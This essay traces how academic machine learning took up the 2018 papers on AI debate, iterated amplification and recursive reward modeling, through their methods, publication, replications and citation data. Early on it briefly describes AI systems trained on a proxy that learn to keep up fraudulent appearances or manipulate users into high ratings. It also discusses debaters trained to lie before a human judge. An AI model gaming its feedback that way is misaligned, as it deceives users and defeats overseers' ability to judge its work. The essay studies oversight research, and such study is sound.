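# How academic machine learning received the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and reward modeling

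## The three 2018 papers and the audiences they addressed

In 2018, researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, posted three papers on how to accurately supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge. In October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts that the current model can answer, and the model learns from the combined result. In November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out recursive reward modeling, in which systems that people have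 already trained help them evaluate the next, harder task.

The three papers were written like other machine learning papers, with abstracts, comparisons to related work and long reference lists. Some of the ideas had already circulated as blog posts among people worried about advanced AI. University researchers may have taken up the problem because it now reached them in a familiar format. Or the papers may have mostly found readers who would have read the blog posts anyway. To judge between these explanations, we need to know what the papers propose and who their intended readers were, and we need a rule for who counts as outside that group of worried people.

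### The supervision problem

Training a system requires a measure of its performance that the training procedure can increase. In Go, the rules supply this measure because every game ends in a win or a loss, while for labelling photographs, people supply it. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks where neither source works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do such a task, or tell by watching whether a machine is doing it well. Several years of economic growth might show whether a policy was any good, but learning from such feedback would be very slow.

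Developers who can't directly measure what they want usually train on a proxy they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard on that proxy may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Suppose a city engineer has a hundred-page design report for a new transit line and one afternoon to judge an AI system's answers about the largest risk in building it. (The hundred-page document and the question about risks come from the amplification paper; the engineer is invented.) If she rates answers by how convincing they sound, a confident paragraph about construction noise may beat a correct remark that the soil survey on page 61 contradicts the cost estimate, because she has no time to check it. Collecting more of her ratings does not help, because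 they all have the same flaw. Each of the 2018 proposals tries to help her make better use of her limited time.

### How each proposal works

Iterated amplification gives the engineer assistants, which are copies of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. In one round, the engineer breaks the question about the largest risk into smaller ones about what the design assumes about the ground under the river, which comparable projects ran over budget, and how soon the line will reach capacity. A copy of X answers each question, and she combines the answers into one. X is then trained, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the team's answer directly from the original question. The next round uses copies of the improved X.

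At first the model X answers at random, so the engineer does no better with it than alone, and X learns only what she can answer without help, such as the figure in a particular table. She can then ask questions one step harder, and X learns to answer those too. If she asks k subquestions each time, the tree of small human judgments behind a single answer grows roughly as kⁿ over n successful rounds. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" therefore describes the process as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, the human expert. The engineer never has to read the whole report. She also doesn't have to answer every question herself, because another model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and that model produces the training data.

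Amplification depends on a person with several copies of the model doing better than one copy alone. A slight improvement is enough, and the copies can work one after another, so the team can be much less efficient than a human organisation and still produce a useful signal. The paper leaves it to later work to establish whether people can break interesting real questions into parts for the copies to answer.

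In debate the engineer does much less. Two systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. She then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system trains to raise its own probability of winning. The report is too long to show her, so the debaters may reveal small pieces of it, which must be genuine.

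One debater might name the river tunnel as the largest risk, and the other the late delivery of trains. The first points to page 61 of the survey, which records sand. The second replies that a later survey, in an appendix, found firm clay. The first then reveals the line in the appendix that shows the later survey covered only the north bank, and the engineer can judge that line herself. She has followed one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, an amateur who counts the final score of a Go game learns something about moves she could not have judged. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

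The proposal depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical question and discusses at length reasons for worry, including that people may believe whatever they already wanted to believe. Wei Dai raised another difficulty on the safety forum LessWrong, in the discussion thread *AI Safety via Debate*. Short debates favour answers that a short argument can defend, so a program whose merit lies in its overall design may lose to one that is only small and fast. In the engineer's case, a danger that comes from twenty minor weaknesses together could lose to one that a debater can point to on a single page. Irving accepted the point, though he thought it could equally be called a bias towards answers that people can be confident of.

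Recursive reward modeling begins with a reward model, which learns from the engineer's feedback to predict which outputs she would approve. A second system, the agent, trains by reinforcement learning to score well on that model. The process becomes recursive when she can no longer judge the outputs herself. She first trains an agent on narrow tasks she can check, such as recomputing a cost table or summarising a chapter. That agent then helps her evaluate a more capable one that assesses or even writes whole design reports, and her better-informed judgments train the next reward model. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes research papers, with another agent reviewing whether the experiments were sound and the result new.

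Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They concede that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, and suggest that asking for an explanation as well restores it. They also see a danger in incomplete checking, because if no assistant looks at maintenance costs, nothing constrains how the agent that writes the reports treats those costs. They leave open whether small mistakes by an early assistant grow into large ones further up the chain.

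The three schemes are closely related. When Vika (2018) announced the DeepMind paper on LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, one commenter took recursive reward modeling to mean splitting the task itself. Leike replied that only the evaluation is split. One agent proposes a plan, another names its largest weakness, and the person takes that weakness into account when judging the plan. He noted that this is close to a two-step debate. His paper calls recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, and Christiano wrote in the same thread that he and Irving thought debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail. Debate and amplification still differ in practice in who looks for the mistake. In the thread on *AI Safety via Debate*, Christiano wrote that amplification may never visit an error deep in the tree of subquestions during training, whereas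 a debater who stands to win by exposing the error could steer the exchange towards it.

The experiments in the 2018 papers were very small. In the debate experiment, two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. In the amplification experiment, a model learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as fast as a model with access to the correct answers. Both experiments used a program in place of a person, so neither tested whether people can perform that role. Leike and colleagues reported no new experiments but reproduced plots from earlier work on Atari games.

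### Who wrote the papers, and for whom

Ten people wrote the three papers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei wrote the debate paper at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Christiano and Amodei wrote the amplification paper with Buck Shlegeris, who worked on it while at OpenAI. Jan Leike, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote the reward modeling paper with David Krueger of Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, who worked on it during an internship at DeepMind. Krueger was the only one of the ten with an academic affiliation.

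The two groups knew each other well. A note at the end of a post by DeepMind (2017) describes Leike, Martic and Legg's ongoing collaboration with Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown. In 2018 Irving and colleagues thanked Leike for comments on early versions of debate, and Leike and colleagues thanked Christiano, Irving and Amodei. Citations between these papers are therefore hardly evidence of outside interest.

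Of the three, "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" reads most like an ordinary conference submission, and a machine learning researcher with no interest in AI safety could have followed all of it. The paper presents amplification as most similar to expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. In expert iteration, a program searches ahead to find better moves than its neural network would pick at a glance, the network trains to imitate the search, and the stronger network makes the next search better. Amplification uses the same loop, but a person splitting questions into parts replaces the search. The key difference, according to the paper, is that amplification has no external objective like winning at Go, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how a person chooses to combine the parts. The paper also compares amplification with inverse reinforcement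 learning (inferring goals from behaviour) and with neural networks that learn algorithms, and it describes the architecture down to the size of its layers. It mentions the safety of future powerful systems only in a few sentences near the beginning and a phrase at the end.

Irving and colleagues addressed a wider mix of readers. For theorists, they drew an analogy with complexity classes, which sort problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. In this analogy, a judge who only checks direct answers could handle problems in the class NP, while debate with perfect play could handle those in the much larger class PSPACE. For reinforcement learning researchers, they presented debate as another game for self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as in Go and Dota 2. They also cited psychologists on belief bias. They closed by calling for theory in which judges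 make errors and debaters have limited computing power, human experiments on moral questions where the judge is biased, more machine learning games that imitate human judging, and debates in natural language with real people as soon as possible. They also encouraged readers to look for similar proposals.

Leike and colleagues appealed most directly to a single field. They called their research direction "shovel-ready" and explained how a deep reinforcement learning group could start at once. The group could take an existing game or simulator, hide its built-in score from the learning algorithm, use that score to generate artificial feedback, and compare the learned reward with the real one. They listed five challenges and ten approaches, nearly all with references to mainstream work, and argued that the direction could benefit from any advance in supervised or reinforcement learning.

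Some of the intended readers were potential colleagues. In March 2018 Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that DeepMind's safety team most lacked people with a machine learning PhD or similar experience. OpenAI's summary of amplification, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), closes by inviting interested readers to consider joining the laboratory. A paper that draws a student from a university to a laboratory has reached an academic reader, even though that reader's later work will look like the work of an insider.

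One early sign that the academic form helped comprehension comes from an insider. In the thread under Vika's post, someone asked Leike how his proposal related to Christiano's. He answered that he was not entirely sure and that other people also seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda. He named the October paper and an explanation of iterated distillation and amplification as the two clearest expositions he knew.

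### Sorting academic from insider engagement

Any rule for calling later work academic has to start with the lead author's employer at the time. If the employer is a university, the work can count as academic, and students are classed with their university. If it is an AI laboratory or an AI safety organisation, the work counts as insider work wherever it appeared. By that test, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a survey that grew out of a forum post with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, is insider work.

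A university-led paper counts as mixed if a co-author wrote one of the 2018 papers or works at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the laboratory that Amodei co-founded in 2021. It also counts as mixed if it received money from a funder whose stated aim is AI safety, even if the money is public. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, acknowledges support from an Australian government department, with the country's AI Safety Institute as collaborator, for research into alignment tools. It would therefore be mixed even if every author worked at a university.

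Where a paper was published is the weakest evidence of academic uptake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) repaired a weakness in the theory of the original debate game and appeared in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading peer-reviewed conferences. All three authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Irving was the lead author of the 2018 debate paper. The paper's acceptance therefore shows that reviewers found the theorems worth publishing, but not that anyone at a university had taken up the problem.

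Academic reactions also appeared outside academic venues. In May 2018, MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* carried comments on the debate proposal from three university researchers. Vincent Conitzer of Duke thought it early but promising. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon called the idea very interesting but raised a serious objection. To argue about values in terms that a human judge can follow, the systems may already need the solid grasp of human values that the method was supposed to give them. Iyad Rahwan of MIT expected trouble with automating argument in natural language. Procaccia's objection is substantive, but these comments weigh less than a paper or an experiment because a remark to a reporter doesn't commit anyone to further work.

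A seminar in Cambridge shows how the tests can conflict. On 9 May 2018, six days after OpenAI announced debate, Beth Barnes presented the proposal at the university's engineering department in a talk titled *AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, 2018). The listing gives her affiliation as the University of Cambridge. By affiliation and place, this engagement was strongly academic, but the abstract repeats passages word for word from the laboratory's announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018). In November, Leike and colleagues thanked an Elizabeth Barnes, very probably the same person, for detailed feedback on the reward modeling paper. When the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her about debate, the host introduced her as a researcher at OpenAI who had earlier been a research assistant to Legg at DeepMind.

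The seminar is therefore a mixed case. The listing records no tie to either laboratory at the time, so the event would count as academic if judged by that date alone. But the speaker was soon working with the authors, so she was probably interested before the paper came out and brought it to the department herself. The audience may have been hearing the idea for the first time.

Treating such cases as mixed obscures the influence of the papers. A professor who came across one of them by chance, grew interested and then won a safety grant would fall into the same category as Barnes, although the paper is what persuaded the professor. Mixed cases therefore need a separate count, and the order of events, where anyone recorded it, matters more than the label.

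## How the papers were published and what other researchers were given to build on

The three 2018 papers look like conference papers, but none seems to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. The authors posted them on arXiv, a server where machine learning researchers share papers before or instead of formal publication, and the laboratories announced each one in a blog post. No record has turned up of any of the three being submitted to, accepted by or rejected from a conference or workshop. But an unsuccessful submission could have left no public trace, because NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, did not publish the papers they rejected in those years.

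The evidence that the papers remained preprints is best for debate. ML Anthology's page for Geoffrey Irving lists seven conference and journal papers, and the 2018 debate paper is not among them. The bibliographic database ADS lists the reward modeling paper by Leike and colleagues only as a preprint. For amplification, the only evidence is that no other version has surfaced.

Four of the ten people who wrote the three preprints, Irving, Leike, Legg and Amodei, did get work on human feedback through peer review. With two others, they wrote a NeurIPS 2018 paper, also listed in ML Anthology, on learning Atari games from people's preferences and demonstrations. The type of evidence probably made the difference. Atari games have a built-in score, so a reviewer can see whether a new training method works, whereas the preprints on debate and reward modeling consisted mostly of argument.

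OpenAI openly described both methods as early work. When Irving and colleagues announced debate in May 2018, they called their experiments "quite preliminary". In October, OpenAI wrote of amplification that it had "decided to present it in its preliminary state" because it might prove to be a scalable approach to safety. It planned to bring in human trainers later. A reviewer looking for evidence that either method helps people supervise work beyond their own abilities would have found none. Authors can post a preprint without answering that objection, but nobody is obliged to read it, whereas conference reviewers must read the papers they are assigned.

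### Rebuilding the amplification experiment

A university group that wanted to build on amplification could have started by repeating the experiments, which needed little compute. In one task, the model is given a shuffle σ of up to 64 items, which sends each item x to σ(x), and must compute where x ends up after k shuffles. For a question about 2k shuffles, the program that stands in for the human expert queries the model for where x ends up after k shuffles, then for where that item ends up after k more, because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). For an odd number, the program looks up the extra shuffle itself.

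Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The model was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with six layers for processing the problem and three for answering questions about it. The experiments required no private data or paid judges, and a university could probably have provided the computing.

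It is less clear what such a group would have learned, since the experiments involved no people. Christiano and colleagues thought that imitating how a person splits questions might require a high-quality language model. Training would also require a set of questions broad enough to include every subquestion that might come up. That same year, Irving and colleagues judged natural language modeling insufficient for debates in words, and amplification on real questions would have faced the same problem.

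The code released with the amplification paper was little help to other researchers. Christiano and Shlegeris had written it to produce the paper's results. It was released under the permissive MIT licence with a README that begins "Do not expect this code to run." According to the README, the code was "not intended to allow other researchers to reproduce those results", and nobody would maintain or improve it. Research code is often in poor shape, but a doctoral student who read this notice would have had good reason to choose another topic.

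William Saunders and Richard Möhn later adapted the code to run on an ordinary computer, without the cluster software that large laboratories use. In their version, a very small model gets close to 100% accuracy on the shuffling task after about 4,000 training steps, which take about 25 minutes without a graphics card. Saunders added a task on logical satisfiability. Möhn examined what happens to learning when the expert sometimes makes mistakes, a question the original experiments had left out. He also set out to adapt the system to reinforcement learning, one of the extensions that Christiano and colleagues had left for later.

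Neither Möhn nor Saunders had written the original paper, but both had ties to Christiano, who co-wrote it. Möhn thanks Christiano in his project's documentation for funding and advice. Saunders worked on amplification with Ought, a nonprofit that had Christiano on its board. The repair shows that people who already cared about amplification were willing to do tedious work for it, but it is not evidence that a university group wanted to do such work.

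### Invitations to outsiders

Ought made the most direct appeal to machine learning researchers. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) explained the method and outlined three projects in about twenty pages. The first was to apply amplification to high-school mathematics and test whether a model that learns to decompose problems does better than one trained by ordinary supervised learning. The second was to train neural networks on the internal steps of conventional computer programs. The third was to let a model spend more computation on some inputs than on others and test whether this made amplification more robust and efficient. Evans and colleagues were not working on the projects themselves, but they wanted to encourage research and were open to collaboration.

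An outsider needed no human judges for any of this, because mathematics problems come with answers and a computer program can record its own steps. No university project is known to have followed one of the three outlines, though Möhn did consult the document when he was choosing his topic. One reason may be that the proposals used tasks where correct answers already exist. On such tasks a researcher can train on the answers, and in its own experiments OpenAI had aimed only to match that approach with less information. A researcher worried about tasks without answers would see why this was useful, but one who just wanted a better mathematics model might not, unless amplification did better than training on the answers.

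OpenAI accompanied the debate paper with a public website where three people could play the debate game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. Two players see the photograph, and one of them has to lie about it. The third person, the judge, sees only the rectangles that the players draw on the image while they describe what is inside. Each player may also reveal a single pixel, which is always genuine. In games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win. Playing required no data, model or money, and MIT Technology Review described the site to a general audience.

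The game was a weak scientific instrument. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a judge can ruin it by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar can't invent them fast enough, though an AI system might be able to. One player who wrote up several rounds had an advantage when playing the honest side because they knew that dogs don't have tortoiseshell coats, but worried that a judge who didn't know this would believe an invented fact just as readily. The same player found that one pixel can hardly settle whether an animal has whiskers. No university study that used the website has come to light.

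The experiment with handwritten digits was easy to repeat with modest means. A team at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to do safety research, rebuilt it and got similar results. The team then tried images of clothing, on which the honest player won somewhat less often, and trained a digit classifier from the outcomes of debates without showing it the true labels. Because they lacked computing power, they tested their strongest debaters on 100 images, compared with 10,000 in the original experiment. Irving advised the team, whose members were outsiders to the laboratory but already interested in AI safety.

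Irving and Amanda Askell wanted to reach social scientists. Their 2019 paper appeared in Distill, an online peer-reviewed journal, five years before ICML published work on the theory of debate. They argued that the largest uncertainty about debate was whether people are good enough judges, and that researchers could test this without waiting for better AI by having two people debate and a third judge. They called this a pure social science experiment that would require no machine learning background.

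The experiment was harder to design than it sounds. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the limit. Tone of voice and hesitation should not reveal which debater is lying. Above all, the experimenters have to train debaters and look for the strongest strategy they can find. It is not enough for honest debaters to win on average, because early results will be too optimistic if practice makes liars better.

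Such a study needs almost no computing but a lot of people. Irving and Askell admitted that expert debaters could be difficult or expensive to find, and that experts often have practice only at telling the truth. They suggested spending more money, or broadening what counts as expertise to include subjects like football and cricket. The eventual training data could cost much more. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell said that, with the methods of the time, researchers could not rule out needing millions to tens of millions of short human interactions. She was speaking at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. The appeal to social scientists therefore went first to an audience that was already sympathetic, because many of its members took the risks of advanced AI seriously.

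In an informal trial that Irving and Askell ran, a layperson judged a debate about whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. Irving told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that his thinking on this had changed since 2018. He now considered it plainly wrong to keep the judge silent until the end, because people need to ask for clarification and reveal their misunderstandings.

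He also told Filan that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run human debate experiments. The human work he could cite in 2022 had therefore been done inside OpenAI, although university groups later ran studies with human judges. Barnes worked for the method's inventor, whereas a social scientist who answered the 2019 call would have had to recruit debaters, pay judges and explain to colleagues why debates between people were relevant to machines that did not yet exist.

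### Two papers with more to build on

An earlier paper had given other researchers an easier start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which they preferred, and trained a reward model on their choices. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, then called NIPS. Its six authors worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and five of them later co-wrote at least one of the 2018 papers.

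The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also taught agents new behaviours with about an hour of human time. A university group could supply that much time and check the results against the games' own scores. Most important, the experiment tested the paper's main claim, that people's comparisons can replace a programmed reward, whereas the amplification experiment did not test the main claim of its own paper.

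By 2024, training on human feedback was standard practice, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a core part of training modern language model assistants. But the five papers it cites for the method, including the one from 2017, all came from AI laboratories. Peer review and an affordable experiment made the 2017 work available to universities, and the laboratories then did much to make it standard practice.

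Burns and colleagues wrote their own paper at OpenAI, released it in 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024. They replaced the problem of people supervising systems smarter than themselves with one that researchers can study now. A small model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, with mistakes. A larger model trains on those flawed labels. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trains on correct answers. The outcome is a single number, the performance gap recovered:

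PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct answers 80%, and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would score 0.

On 22 public language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a training term that favors GPT-4's own confident predictions. Without that term, GPT-4 recovered only about 10% of the gap on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models.

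OpenAI published the code. Outsiders couldn't get the GPT-4 models that Burns and colleagues trained or the ChatGPT preference data, but the design works with any pair of a weaker and a stronger model, so a student with two open models and a public dataset can run it without paying judges. Researchers can also report whether a new training method raises the PGR, the kind of target that machine learning papers usually have.

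Burns and colleagues, who included Jan Leike, the lead author of the reward modeling paper, cite all three 2018 proposals among work that faced the core problem but was "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". They also tried an idea close to amplification and recursive reward modeling, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still. On chess puzzles, this chain did better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. Otherwise, they ask how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor that stays weak, whereas debate and amplification try to improve the supervisor's judgment. A university paper on weak-to-strong generalization is therefore not necessarily a response to the 2018 papers.

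### Format or timing

University groups took up the weak-to-strong setup much faster than they had taken up amplification. The code, the metric and the conference may have helped, but the paper also arrived when far more researchers were working on language models. It could not have been written in 2018. Burns and colleagues used models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and they attribute the effect to abilities that a strong pretrained model already has and that the weak labels only bring out.

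The early history of debate suggests that a lack of technology held the work back more than a lack of code. In March 2019 Irving said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), that language models might manage a question, an answer and one counterargument, but not a full debate. More than three years later, when he led a team at DeepMind and had access to its models, he told Filan that he still had not implemented the whole system, with long debates over many rounds. If the inventor of debate could not yet run it as he intended, better documentation would not have enabled a university group to do so.

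Timing doesn't explain everything. The 2017 preferences paper came before capable language models and still gave academics a complete experiment, because its claim could be tested in a video game. The debates between people that Irving and Askell proposed needed no AI. Peer review at Distill did not remove the other obstacles, which were the need for money and skilled debaters and the lack of an obvious reward for psychologists.

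Having something to run did not by itself bring in universities either. The debate website worked from the first day, the camp's team rebuilt the digit experiment with little computing power, and Möhn's version of the amplification code could run on a single computer. All three mostly served people who were already interested, and none offered a result that would matter to anyone else. A language researcher would have learned nothing about language from a higher score on the shuffling task, whereas a better way to train GPT-4 on flawed labels could be useful to anyone who has to work with bad data.

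## Citation counts and the share of safety papers at machine learning conferences

One web page of publication data lists 163 citations for the 2018 debate paper, and another lists 219. Neither figure should be used to judge who read the paper. A citation total means little without the name of the index and the date, and even a reliable total does not separate citations by Irving's colleagues from those by strangers.

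### Why citation totals differ

The papers' citation counts are hard to establish, partly because the papers remained preprints. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists debate and amplification only under CoRR, the computing section of arXiv. An index of journals and conference proceedings may have no entry for a preprint. The preprint's count then depends on matching references in other papers, which give the title and year in different ways. The arXiv page for the debate paper by Irving and colleagues links to several outside indexes, including Google Scholar and NASA ADS, a database for astronomers and physicists. Each has its own coverage and matching rules.

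A single interested reader can add one, two or four citations to the debate paper's count, depending on the index. Suppose a doctoral student cites the debate paper in a workshop paper, posts a longer version on arXiv, publishes that version at a conference and reuses it as a thesis chapter. An index that lists all four versions separately will show four citations. One that merges the three papers but keeps the thesis separate will show two, and one that covers only the main conference will show one.

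In January 2020, Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb ran the same searches for safety research on three indexes for their paper *AI safety* (2020). Web of Science held few papers on such a new subject. Google Scholar held many papers of very uneven quality, including important preprints. The researchers preferred Scopus as a compromise. A citation count for the debate paper from Web of Science would therefore omit much of the literature most likely to cite it, while a count from Google Scholar would include a lot of work that had not been peer reviewed.

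The 2017 preferences paper almost certainly has far more citations than any of the three 2018 papers, because anyone who writes about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a reason to cite the early work. Measuring the gap would require counts from the same index on the same day. The preferences paper exists as both a preprint and a NeurIPS paper, so an index that fails to merge the two will undercount it. Even a careful comparison would mostly reflect RLHF's success as a product technique, rather than a preference among university researchers for the 2017 paper's argument over those of 2018.

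Counts by year are more useful than totals, but they need a correction for the growth of the field:

citations in a year = papers published that year × share of those papers that cite the work

The machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 2,701 papers in 2019. In 2026, ICML and ICLR alone accepted 11,979. If the same share of papers cited the debate paper in both years, its yearly citations from these conferences would more than quadruple even if interest in it had not grown. Citations from safety papers need an even larger correction, because the number of safety papers at these conferences grew more than a hundredfold over the same period. Citations should therefore rise steeply for almost any safety paper from 2018 that people still remember.

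### A database that started from safety organisations

In 2020 two volunteers compiled a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly, to help donors judge the organisations that produce it. They tried to include nearly all the conventional papers, books and reports that seventeen organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought, produced from 2016 to 2020, and listed about 360. Their coverage of other material, such as blog posts and older work, was less complete and came to about 570 items.

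The compilers took citation counts from Google Scholar and listed the most-cited works for each year. Their software retrieved totals but not the dates of the citing papers, so the lists cannot show whether interest in a 2018 paper was rising or fading by 2020. More importantly, the compilers included only works that owed their existence to concern about transformative AI, leaving out papers that researchers would probably have written anyway.

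A commenter on the announcement complained that the result favoured large organisations. The database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but omitted a paper on common image corruptions that had the same first author and publication year. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The commenter said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, and that this bias would most hurt doctoral students without such co-authors.

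One of the compilers replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, large or small, because the quickest way to find papers was to ask those organisations for theirs. The compiler added the missing paper for now but expected to drop it later, because it would have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The commenter answered that about half of DeepMind's robustness papers would also fail that test. The compiler agreed and was ready to drop most of them.

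The 2018 papers qualified easily because they came from listed organisations and their purpose was plain. A high position would show only that a paper stood out among work by safety organisations, since the list had already excluded most of academic machine learning. In the same discussion, the compiler remarked that judging whether a paper was notable would require knowing how often safety papers cite it. Academic uptake should instead be judged by the number of citations from all other papers.

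The database also provides rough evidence that the safety organisations did not move towards academic publishing in the first two years after 2018. Their output of conventional technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and most of the fall was in conference papers. With technical work from all other organisations included, the total fell from 92 to 82. With blog posts and other web content added, it rose from 125 to 161.

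The compilers could not explain the fall, but suggested the pandemic, a shift to blog posts, and the delay before recent papers appear in review articles and on organisations' websites as possible reasons. They also warned that they had collected blog posts haphazardly and that a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. The numbers are too weak to show a retreat from conferences, but they also do not support the idea that the 2018 papers started a general move towards conference publication.

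### Reward learning as an older field

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) avoids the bias towards safety organisations by starting from the whole scientific literature. It uses a map of science from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The map groups papers that cite each other heavily into clusters.

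Toner and Acharya looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half of the papers were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and discarded any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Three of them, with 4,039 papers, concerned reward learning.

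The most-cited work in these three clusters was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, followed by papers from 2004 and 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning. A university researcher who published on reward learning in 2019 could therefore be continuing a line of robotics research almost twenty years old, without having read Leike and colleagues. Toner and Acharya noted that much of the work seemed to have motives other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Publications in these clusters also grew more steadily than those on robustness, of which there were almost none before 2014.

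Their estimates of relevance are rough. For the cluster on inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback, probably the nearest to reward modeling, they give 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. They also warn that some work on reward learning with deep reinforcement learning may be in general clusters that they did not count. That could easily be true of the 2017 preferences paper, which trained agents on Atari games. Their keywords included "human feedback" and "scalable supervision" but neither "debate" nor "amplification", so they could have missed a small literature on either proposal.

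They also found one cluster that fit none of their three topics. It contained 1,268 papers on the future of AI, and they judged 41% of them relevant to safety. Its most-cited work was *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's popular 2005 book. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and four others, was second, followed by two books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*.

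*Concrete Problems* is the closest precedent for the 2018 papers. Toner and Acharya describe it as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers that turned philosophical worries into technical problems. It discusses robustness at length, but its citation links placed it among books about superintelligence, not in any of the three robustness clusters. The map is coarse, and many robustness researchers may also have cited the paper. Still, *Concrete Problems* had an academic format and shared two authors with the 2018 papers, and it drew a large part of its citations from a literature that was already discussing advanced AI.

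### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

The 15,197 papers Toner and Acharya counted make up 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million in all clusters where most papers concern AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the same Georgetown centre, reported a higher share. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research, and yearly output grew by 315%.

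ETO counted more kinds of work. Its examples of prominent clusters include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Toner and Acharya did not search for. Its period also begins in 2017, when the growth was already under way, whereas the older clusters include papers from before the deep learning boom. Both estimates depend mainly on publications with some English text. ETO omits articles without an English title or abstract, which probably lowers its count, especially for China.

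ETO also found that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The safety average includes work on data poisoning, fairness and explainable models, so it does not show how much academic interest there was in scalable oversight.

Juric and colleagues adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but their broad search still collected many papers far from the concerns of the 2018 papers. *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the collected papers, the most of any technical journal. Decision trees were a keyword in 1,017 papers and fuzzy systems in 929. The search for value alignment required the words "artificial" and "ethics" as well as a phrase such as "alignment problem", and a technical paper about training a model on human judgments might well lack one of these.

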